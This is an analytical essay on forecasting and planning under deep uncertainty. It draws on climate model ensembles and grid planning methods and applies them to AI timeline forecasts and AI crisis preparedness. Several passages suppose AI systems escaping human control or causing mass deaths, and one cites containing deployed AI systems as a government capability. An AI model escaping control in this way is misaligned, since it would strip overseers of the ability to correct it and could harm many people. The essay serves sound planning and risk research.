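Climate scientists call a set of models an ensemble of opportunity when it consists of the models that research centres happened to have and were willing to run. Such a set isn't a random sample of all the ways the climate might work, so if 20 of 25 models project less than 3°C of warming, it doesn't follow that the chance of staying below 3°C is 80 per cent.

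The models are also related. *Model dependence in multi-model climate ensembles* (Abramowitz, Herger and colleagues, 2019) explains that researchers often combine models in the expectation that each is an independent estimate. But modelling centres borrow components that work well. The British and Norwegian models use the same ocean model, for example, and several American, Canadian and European models use the same scheme for radiation in cloudy air. Some centres submit two or three versions of one model, which count two or three times in a simple average.

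Even models with no code in common may leave out the same process or simplify it in the same way. In a set of slides, the climate scientist Saravanan gives the example of surface temperatures in the tropical Pacific, whose observed trend from 1958 to 2020 differs from what the models simulate. Because the models share this error, their spread doesn't indicate its size. The 170 simulations that underestimated the role of wind in western Europe's hottest days are a similar case.

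A spread can also be too wide, for instance if the ensemble includes models with serious and obvious faults. But the more common worry is that it is too narrow, and the IPCC has published temperature projections with wider ranges than the models gave.

### Counting independent models

The effect of shared errors can be worked out if they are simple enough. Suppose that n models have errors of the same typical size σ, and that the errors of any two have correlation r. The variance of the error in their average is then σ²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. The average of m independent models would have an error variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent models:

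m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Thirty models with an error correlation of 0.3 count as about 3 independent models (30/9.7). Five forecasts with a correlation of 0.7 count as about 1.3 (5/3.8). Adding models soon helps very little, because the equivalent number of independent models, m, cannot exceed 1/r, where r is the error correlation. With a correlation of 0.3, a thousand models would count as only 3.3. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, studied limits of this kind for sources with normally distributed errors and called them "remarkably low".

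Shared errors also make the spread understate the uncertainty. Errors that all models share move them together, so they don't show up in the differences between models. The variance between models is only σ²(1 − r) on average. Suppose five forecasts of some date have a standard deviation of three years. The standard error of their average would be 1.3 years if their errors were independent, but with a correlation of 0.7 it is 4.8 years, which is larger than the spread itself.

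*CMIP3 ensemble spread, model similarity, and climate prediction uncertainty* (2009) derives how much to widen the spread for a given correlation and applies the result to British temperatures in this century. The correlation is difficult to choose, and the paper tries four possibilities.

*On the Number of Effective Climate Models* (Pennell and Reichler, 2010) estimated the overlap from data. Pennell and Reichler compared 24 models with observations of 35 climate quantities, such as rainfall and cloud cover, from 1979 to 1999, and mapped each model's errors. The error maps of two models typically had a correlation of 0.2 to 0.6. With those correlations, the formula above would give an effective number between 1.6 and 4.3 for 24 models. Pennell and Reichler instead used a method based on the whole table of correlations and got three to four.

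They then removed the error pattern that all the models shared, to see how much the models still resembled each other. Two methods now gave estimates of about 7.5 and 9 effective models. One more model would have added 1 to 1.5 per cent to the information in the ensemble, compared with about 4 per cent if the models had been independent. Models from the same centre were the most alike, but there were similarities across the whole ensemble.

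The effective number of models depends on what one measures. For single quantities, it ranged from about 3 to 15. Annan (2017) objects that climate scientists often mention independence but rarely define it well enough to measure it. Errors in simulating the present climate may also differ from errors in projecting the future one. Even with these caveats, it is not safe to treat 24 models as 24 independent estimates.

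### Hot models

Modelling centres began releasing the sixth generation of CMIP models around 2019. Zelinka and colleagues reported in *Geophysical Research Letters* in 2020 that 10 of 27 such models had an equilibrium climate sensitivity above 4.5°C, mainly because of how they simulated clouds. Other evidence, including past warming, made such high values unlikely. Lehner and colleagues found that the models also differed from each other more than the previous generation had, partly because they warmed more on average. In 2022 Hausfather and others warned in *Nature* that averaging all the models would overstate future warming.

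One remedy is to give the models different weights. A method that Knutti and colleagues proposed in 2017 combines a model's accuracy with its originality:

wᵢ ∝ exp(−Dᵢ²/σ_D²) / (1 + Σ exp(−Sᵢⱼ²/σ_S²))

Dᵢ is how far model i is from the observations, and Sᵢⱼ is how far it is from model j. The sum runs over all the other models, and the two σ values set how strict the weighting is. If two models are identical, Sᵢⱼ is zero and the term for that pair is one, so each gets half the weight it would otherwise have. Brunner and colleagues found in 2020 that weighting lowered the projected warming, because some of the hot models were worse at reproducing the past climate. But a model that simulates the past well can still be wrong about the future, and centres often tune their models to the same observations that others later use to judge them.

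A simpler method is screening, in which researchers drop the models they consider implausible and average the rest. This is reasonable when there is outside evidence against a model, but much less so when the only objection is that it disagrees with the others, because dropping it then narrows the range without adding information. Katzenberger and colleagues advise excluding a model mainly when it is known to be deeply flawed. A planner may even want to keep a "hot" model, which projects more warming than most, for a stress test.

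The third remedy is to plan by warming level instead of by date, as Bloomfield did for Britain. Suppose a city's hottest days warm by 1.5°C for each degree of global warming in two models, but the world warms by 0.2°C per decade in the first and 0.35°C in the second. Thirty years from now, the hottest days are 0.9°C warmer in the first model and 1.6°C warmer in the second. After one more degree of global warming, they are 1.5°C warmer in both. The models differ only in when that happens, which is after 50 years in the first and 29 in the second.

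A planner can then use even the hot model to study what a warmer world would do to the grid, and take the date when that warming arrives from a better source. The method works only if the speed of warming hardly matters, which is roughly true for summer heat but not for sea level, because the sea takes centuries to respond fully to warming.

### AI timeline models as an ensemble

AI forecasting has no equivalent of CMIP. It has a handful of models, along with surveys and forecasting platforms. Many of them forecast artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people.

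Cotra's Biological Anchors model (2020) uses estimates of how much computation the human brain performs to estimate how much compute it might take to train an AI with similar abilities, then projects when somebody could afford it. Tom Davidson's takeoff model (2023) adds a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research. Epoch AI's GATE (2025) combines a model of AI development with a model of the economy, so that investment responds to what AI can earn. The AI Futures Model simulates how AI gradually takes over coding and research inside an AI company, and uses METR's time horizons to estimate how far away that is.

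Most of the results below come from Sarma and colleagues' review of these methods for RAND. Their figures date from early 2026, and the AI Futures Model result is from November.

| Forecast | Main inputs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Biological Anchors | Brain computation, price of compute, algorithmic efficiency, spending | AGI around 2050 in the original; around 2030 with newer trend data |
| Davidson's takeoff model | Compute needed for AGI, how well AI can replace researchers | Possibly only a few years from AI that slightly speeds up research to AI that replaces researchers |
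| GATE | Compute, share of tasks AI can do, returns on investment | Paths for automation and economic growth under chosen assumptions |
| AI Futures Model | Time horizons, compute, research labour | AI able to replace a company's human researchers in 2027, in its forecasters' own estimates |
| Survey of AI researchers (2023) | Expert judgment | Even chance by 2047 of machines that outperform people at every task |
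| Metaculus, a forecasting platform | Judgment of many volunteers | AGI around 2033, by a relatively easy definition |

It makes no sense to average these results, because they answer different questions. In the 2023 survey, the median date for the full automation of labour was 2116, 69 years later than the median date for machines that could do every task better than people. Climate modellers avoid this problem by agreeing in advance on what to report, such as the average surface temperature.

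The models are also sensitive to different inputs. Published estimates of the brain's compute vary by orders of magnitude, so the one a model uses could be far off. A thousandfold error in the compute needed moves the forecast date by less than three years if effective compute grows twelvefold a year, but by about ten years if growth slows to twofold.

### What the forecasts share

The AI models are related in much the same way as the climate models. Open Philanthropy, a funder of AI safety research, published both Biological Anchors and Davidson's model, and Davidson took his starting estimate of the compute needed for AGI from Biological Anchors. Epoch AI's data on compute and METR's time horizons are standard inputs, so an error in either could affect several forecasts at once. People who answer surveys or bet on forecasting platforms can read the models' results first.

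Sarma and colleagues warn that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, which can lead to correlated errors. But they also say that the shift towards earlier dates is a stronger signal because it appears across independent methods. The warning is more convincing, because if several forecasters moved their dates after seeing the same METR chart, their agreement adds little evidence beyond the chart itself.

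Forecasts can differ widely and still share a mistake. In a 2025 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, a quarter of the experts gave an 81 per cent chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, by 2040, and another quarter gave 30 per cent. If the chance is the same every year, these forecasts imply chances of about 10 per cent and 2 per cent in the first year. A solution within that year would therefore have surprised both groups.

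Nobody knows the error correlation between AI forecasts. Pennell and Reichler could calculate one for climate models because every model simulated the same 35 quantities, which satellites and weather stations had also measured. AI models so far share few outputs that anyone can check. A correlation of 0.7 is a guess, but the conclusion isn't very sensitive to it. Five forecasts would count as 2.3 independent forecasts if the correlation were 0.3, and as 1.1 if it were 0.9.

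### The three-way split for AI

Hawkins and Sutton's split can be tried on AI forecasts, with measurement noise in place of natural variability and the investment path in place of emissions. The example below does this for METR's time horizon, counted in doublings. It uses simple assumptions to show how the shares might change:

- The noise is the uncertainty in METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6. The interval from 5 to 66 hours is 3.7 doublings wide, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.95.
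- Half of the models assume a doubling time of four months and half assume seven.
- Investment either continues as before or slows down enough to halve the growth rate. The slowdown has no effect in the first year, because companies have already ordered the chips.

| Months ahead | Measurement noise | Model differences | Investment path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 90% | 10% | 0% |
| 12 | 69% | 31% | 0% |
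| 24 | 31% | 57% | 12% |
| 36 | 15% | 62% | 23% |

The pattern resembles the climate pattern but unfolds over months instead of decades. Better measurement would help most with forecasts for the coming year. For a forecast three years ahead, even perfect measurement of today's models would remove only 15 per cent of the variance.

The split works less well for AI, for two reasons. First, climate modellers can estimate natural variability by rerunning a model from a different starting state, but nobody can rerun 2024 to see whether reasoning models might have arrived two years later. The table therefore either omits this variability or counts it as differences between models. Second, emissions are almost an outside choice, but investment depends on AI progress because revenue from better models pays for more compute. A forecast of fast progress should therefore also include more investment.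 The three parts don't add up exactly even for climate, but for AI the overlap could be large.

The table also leaves out any error common to all the models. If every forecaster relied on a time horizon that no longer measured anything useful, the shares would be the same.

Planning by level instead of date partly carries over to AI. A company or government could ask what it would need in place once AI can complete month-long projects, and leave forecasting the date to others. As with warming levels, this assumes that the effects depend mainly on the level reached. But if AI reaches that level in one year instead of five, institutions have less time to adapt, and the same capability could do more harm.

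### Compare the models or pool them

Sarma and colleagues judge the field immature. It has few independent models, each usually built by one person or team. Other researchers have not systematically tried to reproduce the results, look for coding errors or test different assumptions. Biological Anchors received thoughtful criticism but did not prompt competing research programmes like those in climate science. Sarma and colleagues compare the field to early climate projection, when the stakes were high and researchers had little chance to check their results. Language models drafted most of the RAND report under the direction of its human researchers, who checked the facts. The report's claim about validation is still fairly easy to accept, because a few published replications would be enough to refute it.

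AI forecasters could follow early climate science and build a model comparison project. The climate version started small, with systematic comparisons of atmospheric models from 1990 and a first phase of CMIP that covered only control runs, in which greenhouse gases stay constant. An AI version could give every team the same path for compute and investment, the same definition of the target and the same cut-off date for data. Each team would report figures that others could check within months, such as the longest time horizon or the speed-up in research. Epoch AI's test of eight growth curves already does something similar for simple trends. With results in a common form, researchers could calculate the three-way split from real model runs and begin to measure how much the models' errors overlap.

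The opposite view is that pooling these models would only produce false precision. Saravanan uses the term "faux precision" for a narrow range with low accuracy, and an average of AI timelines with a small error bar would be a good example. More models of the same kind would hardly help. At a correlation of 0.7, going from five forecasts to ten raises the effective number of independent forecasts from 1.3 to 1.4. A comparison project could make things worse, since standard benchmarks can make models more alike, as Katzenberger and colleagues note. If every team tuned its model to METR's chart, the models would agree more closely but be no more likely to be right.

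The case against pooling is strong, but a project can compare models without averaging them, so these positions conflict less than they seem to. Much of CMIP's value to climate scientists comes from tracing why two models disagree, for example over clouds, and then looking for observations that could resolve the disagreement. For AI, such a comparison might show that two timelines differ by ten years only because one assumes that research labour can replace compute. That finding would be useful even if the average of the two dates were meaningless.

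Variety among forecasts also matters more than their number. Five forecasts with an error correlation of 0.3 give a planner more information than any number of forecasts with a correlation of 0.7. Sarma and colleagues recommend bringing in econometricians, cognitive scientists and historians of technology, who might make different mistakes from the people now building the models. Until someone measures how much the forecasts' errors overlap, a planner can use the spread of AI timelines as a list of futures to prepare for, but not as a measure of how likely each one is or as a limit on how early or late AGI could arrive.

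## Scenarios and robust choice without agreed probabilities

The fourth premise of the argument for borrowing from grid planning is that a planner can make many decisions well with a list of possible futures but no agreed probabilities for them. This mostly holds for grids, because one plan often does tolerably well in every future and the worst losses are not enormously larger than the rest. In AI planning the worst losses can be enormous, and then a planner can hardly avoid judging how likely they are.

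### Testing a plan before predicting the future

Deep uncertainty can be about how actions lead to outcomes as well as how likely the possible futures are. Two utilities that disagree about demand in 2045 face deep uncertainty even if each has a precise forecast, whereas a roulette player faces ordinary uncertainty because everybody accepts the odds.

Analysts usually start with a forecast, find the best plan for it, and check how much worse the plan would perform if the forecast were wrong. Lempert calls this "predict then act" and warns that under deep uncertainty it can end in gridlock, with each side defending its own forecast. The alternative is to start with a plan and look for the futures in which it fails.

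Robust Decision Making, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed around 2000, does this with a computer model. Lempert illustrates it with a study of water quality in Los Angeles. The city had an expensive plan to meet federal standards for the Los Angeles River, and its planners had chosen the best mix of measures as if they knew the future climate.

The researchers first agreed with the people involved on two goals, meeting the standards and keeping the cost reasonable, and on the main uncertainties, climate and land use. Land use matters because rain carries pollution from paved ground into the river. They then combined 47 possible climates with 6 patterns of land use to get 282 futures, and simulated the plan in each one for a 225-square-mile part of the river basin.

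Next, an algorithm searched the results for the simplest conditions that separated success from failure. The plan failed when the heaviest daily rainfall increased and much of the ground stayed paved. If the city carried out its new land-use rules, the climate risk disappeared.

The researchers asked how likely failure was only after they had identified the conditions in which the plan would fail. They compared those conditions with the best local climate study and with the range of IPCC projections, and found in both cases that the plan might fail. Finally, they looked for better plans and compared three.

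| Plan | If the original plan would have been enough | If it would not have been enough |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the original plan | Meets the standards at the lowest cost | Misses the standards, at the highest cost |
| Build an enlarged plan now | Meets the standards at the highest cost | Meets the standards at the lowest cost |
| Start with the original, enlarge it if warning signs appear | Meets the standards at slightly above the lowest cost | Meets the standards at slightly above the lowest cost |

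The third plan is never the cheapest, but it has low regret in both cases. People who disagree about future storms can still agree on it, provided they trust the model of how rain reaches the river. The researchers had such a model, which is the hardest part of the example to reproduce for AI.

*Structuring Decisions Under Deep Uncertainty* (Helgeson, 2018) describes a similar study of Boston's reservoirs, where the goal was to meet demand in full with at least 95 per cent reliability. Analysts worked backwards to find the combinations of rainfall and temperature that would push the existing system below this level. Climate scientists then had to judge only whether the future would be too dry, which is easier than assigning a probability to every possible climate. The drawback is that "too dry" covers both a slight shortage and a disastrous one.

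### From a set of scenarios to a choice

In the United States, FERC's Order 1920, issued in May 2024, requires regional transmission planners to develop at least three "plausible and diverse" scenarios that look at least twenty years ahead, and to repeat the exercise at least every five years. The scenarios must account for seven kinds of factors, including laws, technology costs, power station closures and requests from new generators to connect.

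FERC first proposed four scenarios, one of them built around rare, severe events. In the final order, it instead told planners to test every scenario against extreme weather that disables many power stations or lines over a wide area. This design is better because planners can no longer confine the extreme weather to one scenario and then dismiss it.

The order lets planners decide how to select lines. They can weight the scenarios by probability, for instance, or favour lines that are worth building in most of them. FERC does not require them to select any line.

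One rule that needs no probabilities is minimax regret. The planner works out each plan's regret in each scenario, notes the largest, and chooses the plan whose largest regret is smallest. If plan i costs cᵢⱼ in scenario j, the rule picks the plan that minimises

maxⱼ (cᵢⱼ − minₖ cₖⱼ)

where minₖ cₖⱼ is the cost of the cheapest plan for scenario j. In the example below, a utility chooses between three sizes of build. Costs are net of revenue, so the large build becomes cheaper as demand grows to fill it.

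| Build | Cost with low, middle and high growth | Regret with low, middle and high growth | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 10, 18, 40 | 0, 3, 22 | 22 |
| Medium | 14, 15, 25 | 4, 0, 7 | 7 |
| Large | 22, 20, 18 | 12, 5, 0 | 12 |

Subtracting the lowest cost in each scenario (10, 15 and 18) from each build's cost in that scenario gives the regrets. The medium build has the smallest maximum regret, 7. A planner who considered only the highest possible cost would choose the large build, which never costs more than 22, while the medium one may cost 25. But the utility would have to spend 18 of those 25 units whatever it built, and regret leaves them out. In *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models*, a review of models that combine climate and economics, Cai (2025) likewise considers worst-case rules often too conservative and minimax regret less so.

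### Least-worst regret in Britain and Australia

Grid planners call the rule least-worst regret. Britain's system operator, then part of National Grid, used it in 2014 to advise the government on how much generating capacity to secure for the winter of 2018/19. Too much capacity wastes money and too little risks blackouts, so the operator priced both, at £49 a year for each kilowatt of capacity and £17,000 for each megawatt-hour that customers wanted but did not get.

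At those prices an extra gigawatt costs £49 million a year. It pays for itself if it prevents about 2,900 megawatt-hours of shortfall a year, equivalent to a one-gigawatt shortfall lasting about three hours. That duration is close to Britain's reliability standard, a loss-of-load expectation of three hours a year.

The operator calculated costs for a range of capacity levels under several scenarios and recommended 53.3 GW, the level with the smallest worst-case regret. The government accepted the figure, set aside 2.5 GW for a later auction, and deducted some plants that would run without a contract. In December 2014 it bought 49.3 GW at £19.40 per kilowatt, well under half the £49 assumed in the calculation. If the calculation had used the lower price, buying too much would have caused less regret, and the rule would probably have led to a higher recommendation.

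The operator also used least-worst regret for transmission lines, but only to decide the coming year's spending. In January 2020 it recommended spending £203 million over the next year to keep open the option of building projects worth about £11.1 billion. If it misjudged a scenario, it would lose a year of development work on some projects but would not be left with a finished line that nobody needed.

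Australia's market operator, AEMO, adds probabilities. For its 2022 plan, a panel of stakeholders gave a scenario of rapid change a weight of 50 per cent, a more gradual one 29 per cent, one with large hydrogen exports 17 per cent and one with slow change 4 per cent. AEMO compared plans by their weighted average benefit, and also by their worst regret, with each regret multiplied by its scenario's weight. Weighting the regrets gives up the main advantage of minimax regret, which is that nobody has to agree on weights, but it prevents a scenario that the panel considers very unlikely from determining the whole plan.

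### How the scenario set decides the answer

Suppose the utility in the example drops the high-growth scenario because its managers think it is far-fetched. The largest regret is now 3 for the small build, 4 for the medium one and 12 for the large one, so the utility would choose the small build. Dropping the middle scenario instead would change nothing.

In 2016 the mathematician Stan Zachary showed, using British capacity purchases as an example, that two extreme scenarios determine the method's result whenever costs are convex. Costs are convex when each further step away from the best capacity level costs at least as much as the last. The scenarios in between hardly matter, so a planning team has more reason to work carefully on the extremes than on its central scenario.

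Now suppose all costs in the high-growth scenario are 100 times larger, so the small build costs 4,000, the medium one 2,500 and the large one 1,800. The regrets in that scenario become 2,200, 700 and 0. The large build then has the smallest maximum regret, which is still the 12 units it wastes if growth is low.

The choice changes from the medium build to the large one once the high-growth costs exceed about 1.7 times their original level, far less than a factor of 100. Raising those costs further doesn't change the choice, and the probability of high growth doesn't affect it at any cost level. The utility accepts up to 12 units of waste to protect against high growth, whether its chance is one in three or one in a million.

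Minimax regret is hard to use when the scenarios include AI catastrophes. If an AI system causes mass deaths in one future, the method favours whichever plan does best in that future, almost regardless of how badly it does in the others. A planner may also face two catastrophic futures that call for opposite plans. For example, a company might lose control of its AI because it doesn't slow down, or it might slow down and leave the lead to a reckless rival. The choice then depends on which loss is larger, when both are huge and the estimates are largely invented.

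Grid planners can estimate the cost of a catastrophe in money. At £17,000 per megawatt-hour, a full day without electricity in Britain, where demand averages about 35 GW, would cost about £14 billion. A blackout of that size would probably cost more per unit than a short one, but planners can still compare the estimate with the price of power stations. Nobody has a comparable figure for losing control of an advanced AI system.

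### Which extremes belong in the set

Climate scientists have argued for years about their most extreme scenario, RCP8.5, later revised as SSP5-8.5. Its very high emissions would warm the world by almost 5°C by 2100, and many studies treated it as the expected result of doing nothing. Hausfather and Peters objected in *Nature* in 2020 that it assumed a fivefold increase in coal use by the end of the century. Schwalm and colleagues replied in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* that cumulative emissions from 2005 to 2020 were within 1 per cent of the scenario's, and that it was still useful for planning up to mid-century.

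The researchers who designed the scenarios for the seventh phase of CMIP now agree with the critics. They judged the old high pathway implausible because renewable energy had become cheaper, governments had adopted climate policies and emissions had grown more slowly than the pathway assumed. Their new high scenario has lower emissions.

"Implausible" is a judgment about probability, even though the scenarios have no numerical probabilities. The designers could defend that judgment with evidence accumulated over more than a decade, and they were a recognised group whose decision other researchers would follow.

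AI planners have neither advantage. The best-known short-timeline scenario is *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025. It tells a detailed story in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superhuman within about three years. Sarma and colleagues note that by January 2026 Kokotajlo had moved his expected date for AGI from about 2027 to about 2030. That November, Lifland, another co-author, and his fellow forecasters all expected AI that could replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027. These are somewhat different milestones, but a planner who had dropped the short timeline in January would have regretted it by the end of the year.

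The difference between 2027 and 2030 probably matters for anything that takes two or three years to build, although Sarma and colleagues think it has little operational consequence.

The dispute over extreme scenarios is easier to settle if planners separate testing a plan from choosing one. Including an extreme scenario in a stress test does little harm, because it only shows where a plan fails, and planners can still accept that weakness. Under minimax regret, the same scenario may determine which plan is chosen. A short AI timeline therefore belongs in every stress test, but a planner who lets it decide an expensive choice should be willing to say roughly how likely it is.

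### Proposals to use these methods for AI

Sarma and colleagues advise governments to use AI forecasts to structure scenarios rather than to optimise plans around particular dates. They compare this with defence planning, in which officials prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without first agreeing on its probability. They think when AGI will arrive matters less than how to prepare for a range of possible futures.

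They also describe a dispute over the downsides of preparing early. Some people argue that governments should plan for short timelines because being unprepared would be much worse than preparing too early. If transformative AI arrives only in 2050, a country that built up its testing and technical staff in the 2020s will have wasted little. Others reply that precaution has downsides that are harder to see, such as research that never happens and rules that only large companies can afford to follow. They add that the argument could justify almost any amount of precaution. This is the same problem as with the large build, but stated without numbers.

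Sarma and colleagues respond by looking for investments that are useful whenever AI arrives, such as technical expertise in government, the ability to evaluate AI systems, and forums for international coordination. This is sensible advice for cheap measures, but it does not help with a decision like whether to delay a major training run, where every option has serious downsides in some future.

Mengesha, Collins and colleagues come closer to a working method in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026). They note that governments have prepared too narrowly in the past. Pandemic influenza topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations did not anticipate a virus that people without symptoms could spread. Mengesha and colleagues therefore ask what a government must be able to do across many crises, such as cutting off an AI system already in use.

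They collected scenarios in four classes: loss of control, concentration of power, biological threats and cyberattacks. Within each class they varied three yes-or-no features, such as whether someone intended the harm, to make the scenarios as different as possible. They then rated government capabilities in each scenario, asking, for example, whether a capability would help, whether the government could use it without preparation, and what harm it might do to others.

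The ratings can be used with several decision rules. Joint international action and getting institutions to act both ranked near the top under most rules. But when only capabilities that would change the course of a crisis were counted, getting institutions to act qualified in 4 per cent of scenarios, while containing AI systems already in use qualified in 32 per cent. If most rules do agree, a government could start preparing before it decides how much risk to accept. However, every rule used the same ratings, so an error in the ratings would affect them all.

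Mengesha and colleagues call the results illustrative. They rated only 13 of 65 capabilities, each at most twice, and did the rating themselves. They also acknowledge that the choice of scenarios acts as a hidden weighting. When the US government drew up a national list of emergency capabilities in the 2000s, 12 of its 15 planning scenarios involved terrorism, so the list leaned towards terrorism.

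Another proposal is exploratory modelling, in which researchers run a simulation thousands of times under different assumptions without treating any run as a forecast. *Decision-Making under Deep Uncertainty*, a series of articles for AI governance researchers, recommends simulating how technology and society interact and then searching for policies that perform acceptably on several goals at once.

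No published study seems to have taken an AI policy through all the steps of the Los Angeles example, from a simulation of many futures to a revised plan with results. Mengesha and colleagues write that capability-based planning has "yet to be applied seriously to AI". The main obstacle is that nobody has a tested model of how a licensing rule, for instance, would change the behaviour of AI companies and their rivals, whereas engineers know how water runs off a car park.

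Narrower questions don't need such a model. Suppose a company needs twelve months to build a safeguard that must be ready before AI can complete month-long projects. AI can now do tasks of about a working week, so the time horizon must double roughly twice more. The safeguard will be late if the doubling time is shorter than six months. As with Boston's reservoirs, forecasters then only have to judge whether the doubling time will be above or below six months. If it is seven months, as in the old trend, the company has fourteen months, but if it is 3.6 months, as in the latest estimate, the company has about seven. The company can see that its plan is too slow without choosing between the quadratic and the hyperbola.

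### Hidden probabilities

Planners who use Robust Decision Making often look for a plan that does well enough over the widest range of futures, a rule known as robust satisficing. Mogensen and Thorstad (2020), in *Tough enough?*, ask whether this rule avoids probabilities. To say that one range of futures is wider than another, a planner has to measure both. Counting the futures in which a plan succeeds gives each future the same weight, as if all were equally likely. If the Los Angeles researchers had added fifty more wet climates, the city's plan would have failed in a larger share of futures, even with no change in the city or its weather.

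Mogensen and Thorstad consider a possible defence, in which planners count probability distributions instead of futures and prefer the plan that has a good expected result under most of them. A set of distributions can express a vague state of belief in which no single distribution is the true one, so a weighting of the set would not be a probability. They are not sure this defence succeeds for distributions. It clearly fails for futures, because exactly one future will happen.

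Helgeson argues instead that these methods mainly help people structure a decision, which is worth doing even if the methods supply no rule for the final choice. Decision theorists usually start from a finished table of options, possible states of the world and consequences, but in practice much of the work is drawing up that table.

This is a good defence of the Los Angeles study, because the boundary between success and failure does not depend on how many futures lie on each side of it, and the researchers openly added evidence about likelihood at the end. It is a weaker defence of methods that rank options by the share of scenarios in which they help, as Mengesha and colleagues do.

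Mogensen and Thorstad also object to regret as a measure because a plan's regret depends on which other plans are on the list. Suppose we add to the utility's table a very large build that costs 35 with low growth, 30 with middle growth and 11 with high growth. Its largest regret is 25, so nobody would choose it. But it lowers the best possible cost under high growth from 18 to 11, which raises the medium build's largest regret from 7 to 14. The large build's largest regret is still 12, so the choice switches from the medium build to the large one.

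This matters more when the list of options is itself uncertain. Nordström (2021) argues in *AI under great uncertainty* that public authorities deciding whether and how to use AI often have options, or face consequences, that nobody has identified.

Mogensen and Thorstad prefer a fixed threshold, such as a maximum cost of 25 or a maximum death toll, because adding a new option then cannot change how the existing ones score. They add that a catastrophe is bad in itself, whether or not a better outcome was available. If people learned that a runaway greenhouse effect was already unavoidable, everyone's regret would be zero, but the effect would still be catastrophic.

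A threshold rule has a weakness too, because it ignores how far a plan misses the threshold. When the high-growth costs are 100 times larger, all three builds fail a threshold of 25, and the rule no longer distinguishes a cost of 1,800 from one of 4,000. For AI disasters, planners would need several thresholds so that a plan can still get credit for making a disaster smaller.

### The case for rough probabilities

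The philosopher John Broome, whose view Mogensen and Thorstad discuss, recommends that climate policymakers make their best guess at the probabilities and choose the plan with the best expected result. But a plan that is best under one guess may be terrible under another that the evidence supports equally well.

This objection is more serious the more the choice changes with the guess. With the original costs, the medium build has the lowest expected cost if the chance of high growth is between about 3 and 48 per cent and the remaining probability is split evenly between low and middle growth. Planners who put the chance of high growth at 5 per cent and planners who put it at 40 per cent can therefore agree on the same build. The result is different with the larger costs.

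| Chance of the 100-fold costs | Expected cost of small build | Medium build | Large build |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 53.9 | 39.4 | 38.8 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 18.0 | 17.0 | 22.8 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 14.4 | 14.7 | 21.2 |

The best build is large in the first row, medium in the second and small in the third, but a planner using minimax regret would choose the large build in every row. Knowing just the probability's order of magnitude would be enough to do better. But no record can show whether an event that has never happened has a chance of 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000.

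The most useful result to publish is therefore the range of probabilities for which each plan is best. Some users of Robust Decision Making already do something like this. Mogensen and Thorstad describe a study by Robalino and Lempert that compared carbon taxes, subsidies for clean technology and a combination of the two across 1,611 possible futures. The combination beat taxes alone if severe climate damage was at least moderately likely and the economy was at least moderately likely to depart from the simplest textbook assumptions about learning and economies of scale. Readers can compare these conditions with their own estimates.

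### Overcaution in grid models

As a middle course, some grid models start from the probabilities in the record, consider all distributions close enough to them, and plan for the worst one. Shen, Su and colleagues (2026) found in *On Over-Conservatism under Low-Probability Extreme Events* that a common version of this method exaggerates rare events.

The version they criticise measures closeness by the Wasserstein distance, which is the amount of probability moved multiplied by how far it moves. In their simplest example, the demand left for conventional power stations is 1, 1.5 or 2 on normal days and 4 in an extreme event with a probability of 1 per cent. The model allows a total distance of up to 0.15. The worst case shifts 7.5 percentage points of probability from a demand of 2 to a demand of 4 (0.075 × 2 = 0.15), so the planner prepares for an extreme event with a probability of 8.5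 per cent.

This raises the recommended extra capacity from 0.5 to 1.5, the most that the example allows. A unit of capacity beyond normal needs costs 0.4 and saves 9 if the extreme event happens. At a 1 per cent chance of the event, the expected saving is 0.09, so the unit is not worth building. At 8.5 per cent, the expected saving is 0.77, which is more than the unit costs.

Shen and colleagues add a penalty for large relative changes, so that raising a probability from 1 to 8.5 per cent counts as a much bigger departure than raising one from 33 to 40 per cent. With the penalty, the model treats the event as having a 4.8 per cent chance. By the same arithmetic, an extra unit pays for itself if the chance is above 4.4 per cent, so the penalty may hardly change what the planner builds in this example.

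The benefit was clearer in a test on a small five-node network. The old method raised the probability of an extreme day from 2.2 to 15 per cent, and the new one to 7.5 per cent. The new, less cautious plan had half as much energy storage. On days not used for planning, it cost 8.5 per cent less in normal conditions and left slightly less demand unserved in extreme ones.

The correction works only for extreme events that are already in the data. The penalty is infinite for any outcome with a recorded probability of zero, so the model excludes it. A grid planner with ten years of weather data can usually find at least one bad winter week in it. A planner worried about an unprecedented AI disaster would have to add it by hand and choose its starting probability, and the resulting level of protection would depend heavily on that number.

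## Adaptive plans, warning signs and lead times

The last premise of the argument for borrowing from grid planning is that planners can revise a plan in time. Flood and grid planners often can, because the climate shifts over decades and most of their projects take about ten years to build. But AI capability can grow tenfold while a legislature debates a bill. Companies can react within weeks, but Anthropic's experience in 2026 suggests that even a company monitoring its own models may notice a change only after it has happened.

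### Deciding now what to do later

*Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) combined two older methods into a widely used form of adaptive planning. Planners begin with the measure already in place and identify the conditions under which it would no longer be good enough, called its adaptation tipping point. They then list the measures that could take over and work out the possible sequences, since some choices rule out others later. The result looks like a metro map, with an interchange at each measure's tipping point.

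Planners use this map to choose which actions to take now and which contingent actions to keep in reserve. They also choose indicators to watch, called signposts, and give each one a trigger, the value at which a contingent action starts.

A tipping point is a condition and has no date until someone assumes a rate of change. Suppose that the flood wall around a substation can cope with 30 cm of sea-level rise. It will last 60 years if the sea rises by 5 mm a year and 30 years if it rises by 10 mm. Engineers who disagree about the rate can still agree on the 30 cm. The trigger has to come earlier, because a higher wall takes time to build:

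trigger = limit − rate of change × lead time

With a lead time of ten years, work must start at 25 cm if the sea is rising slowly and at 20 cm if it is rising fast. A trigger of 20 cm is safe in both cases, and at worst the new wall is ready ten years early.

### London and New York

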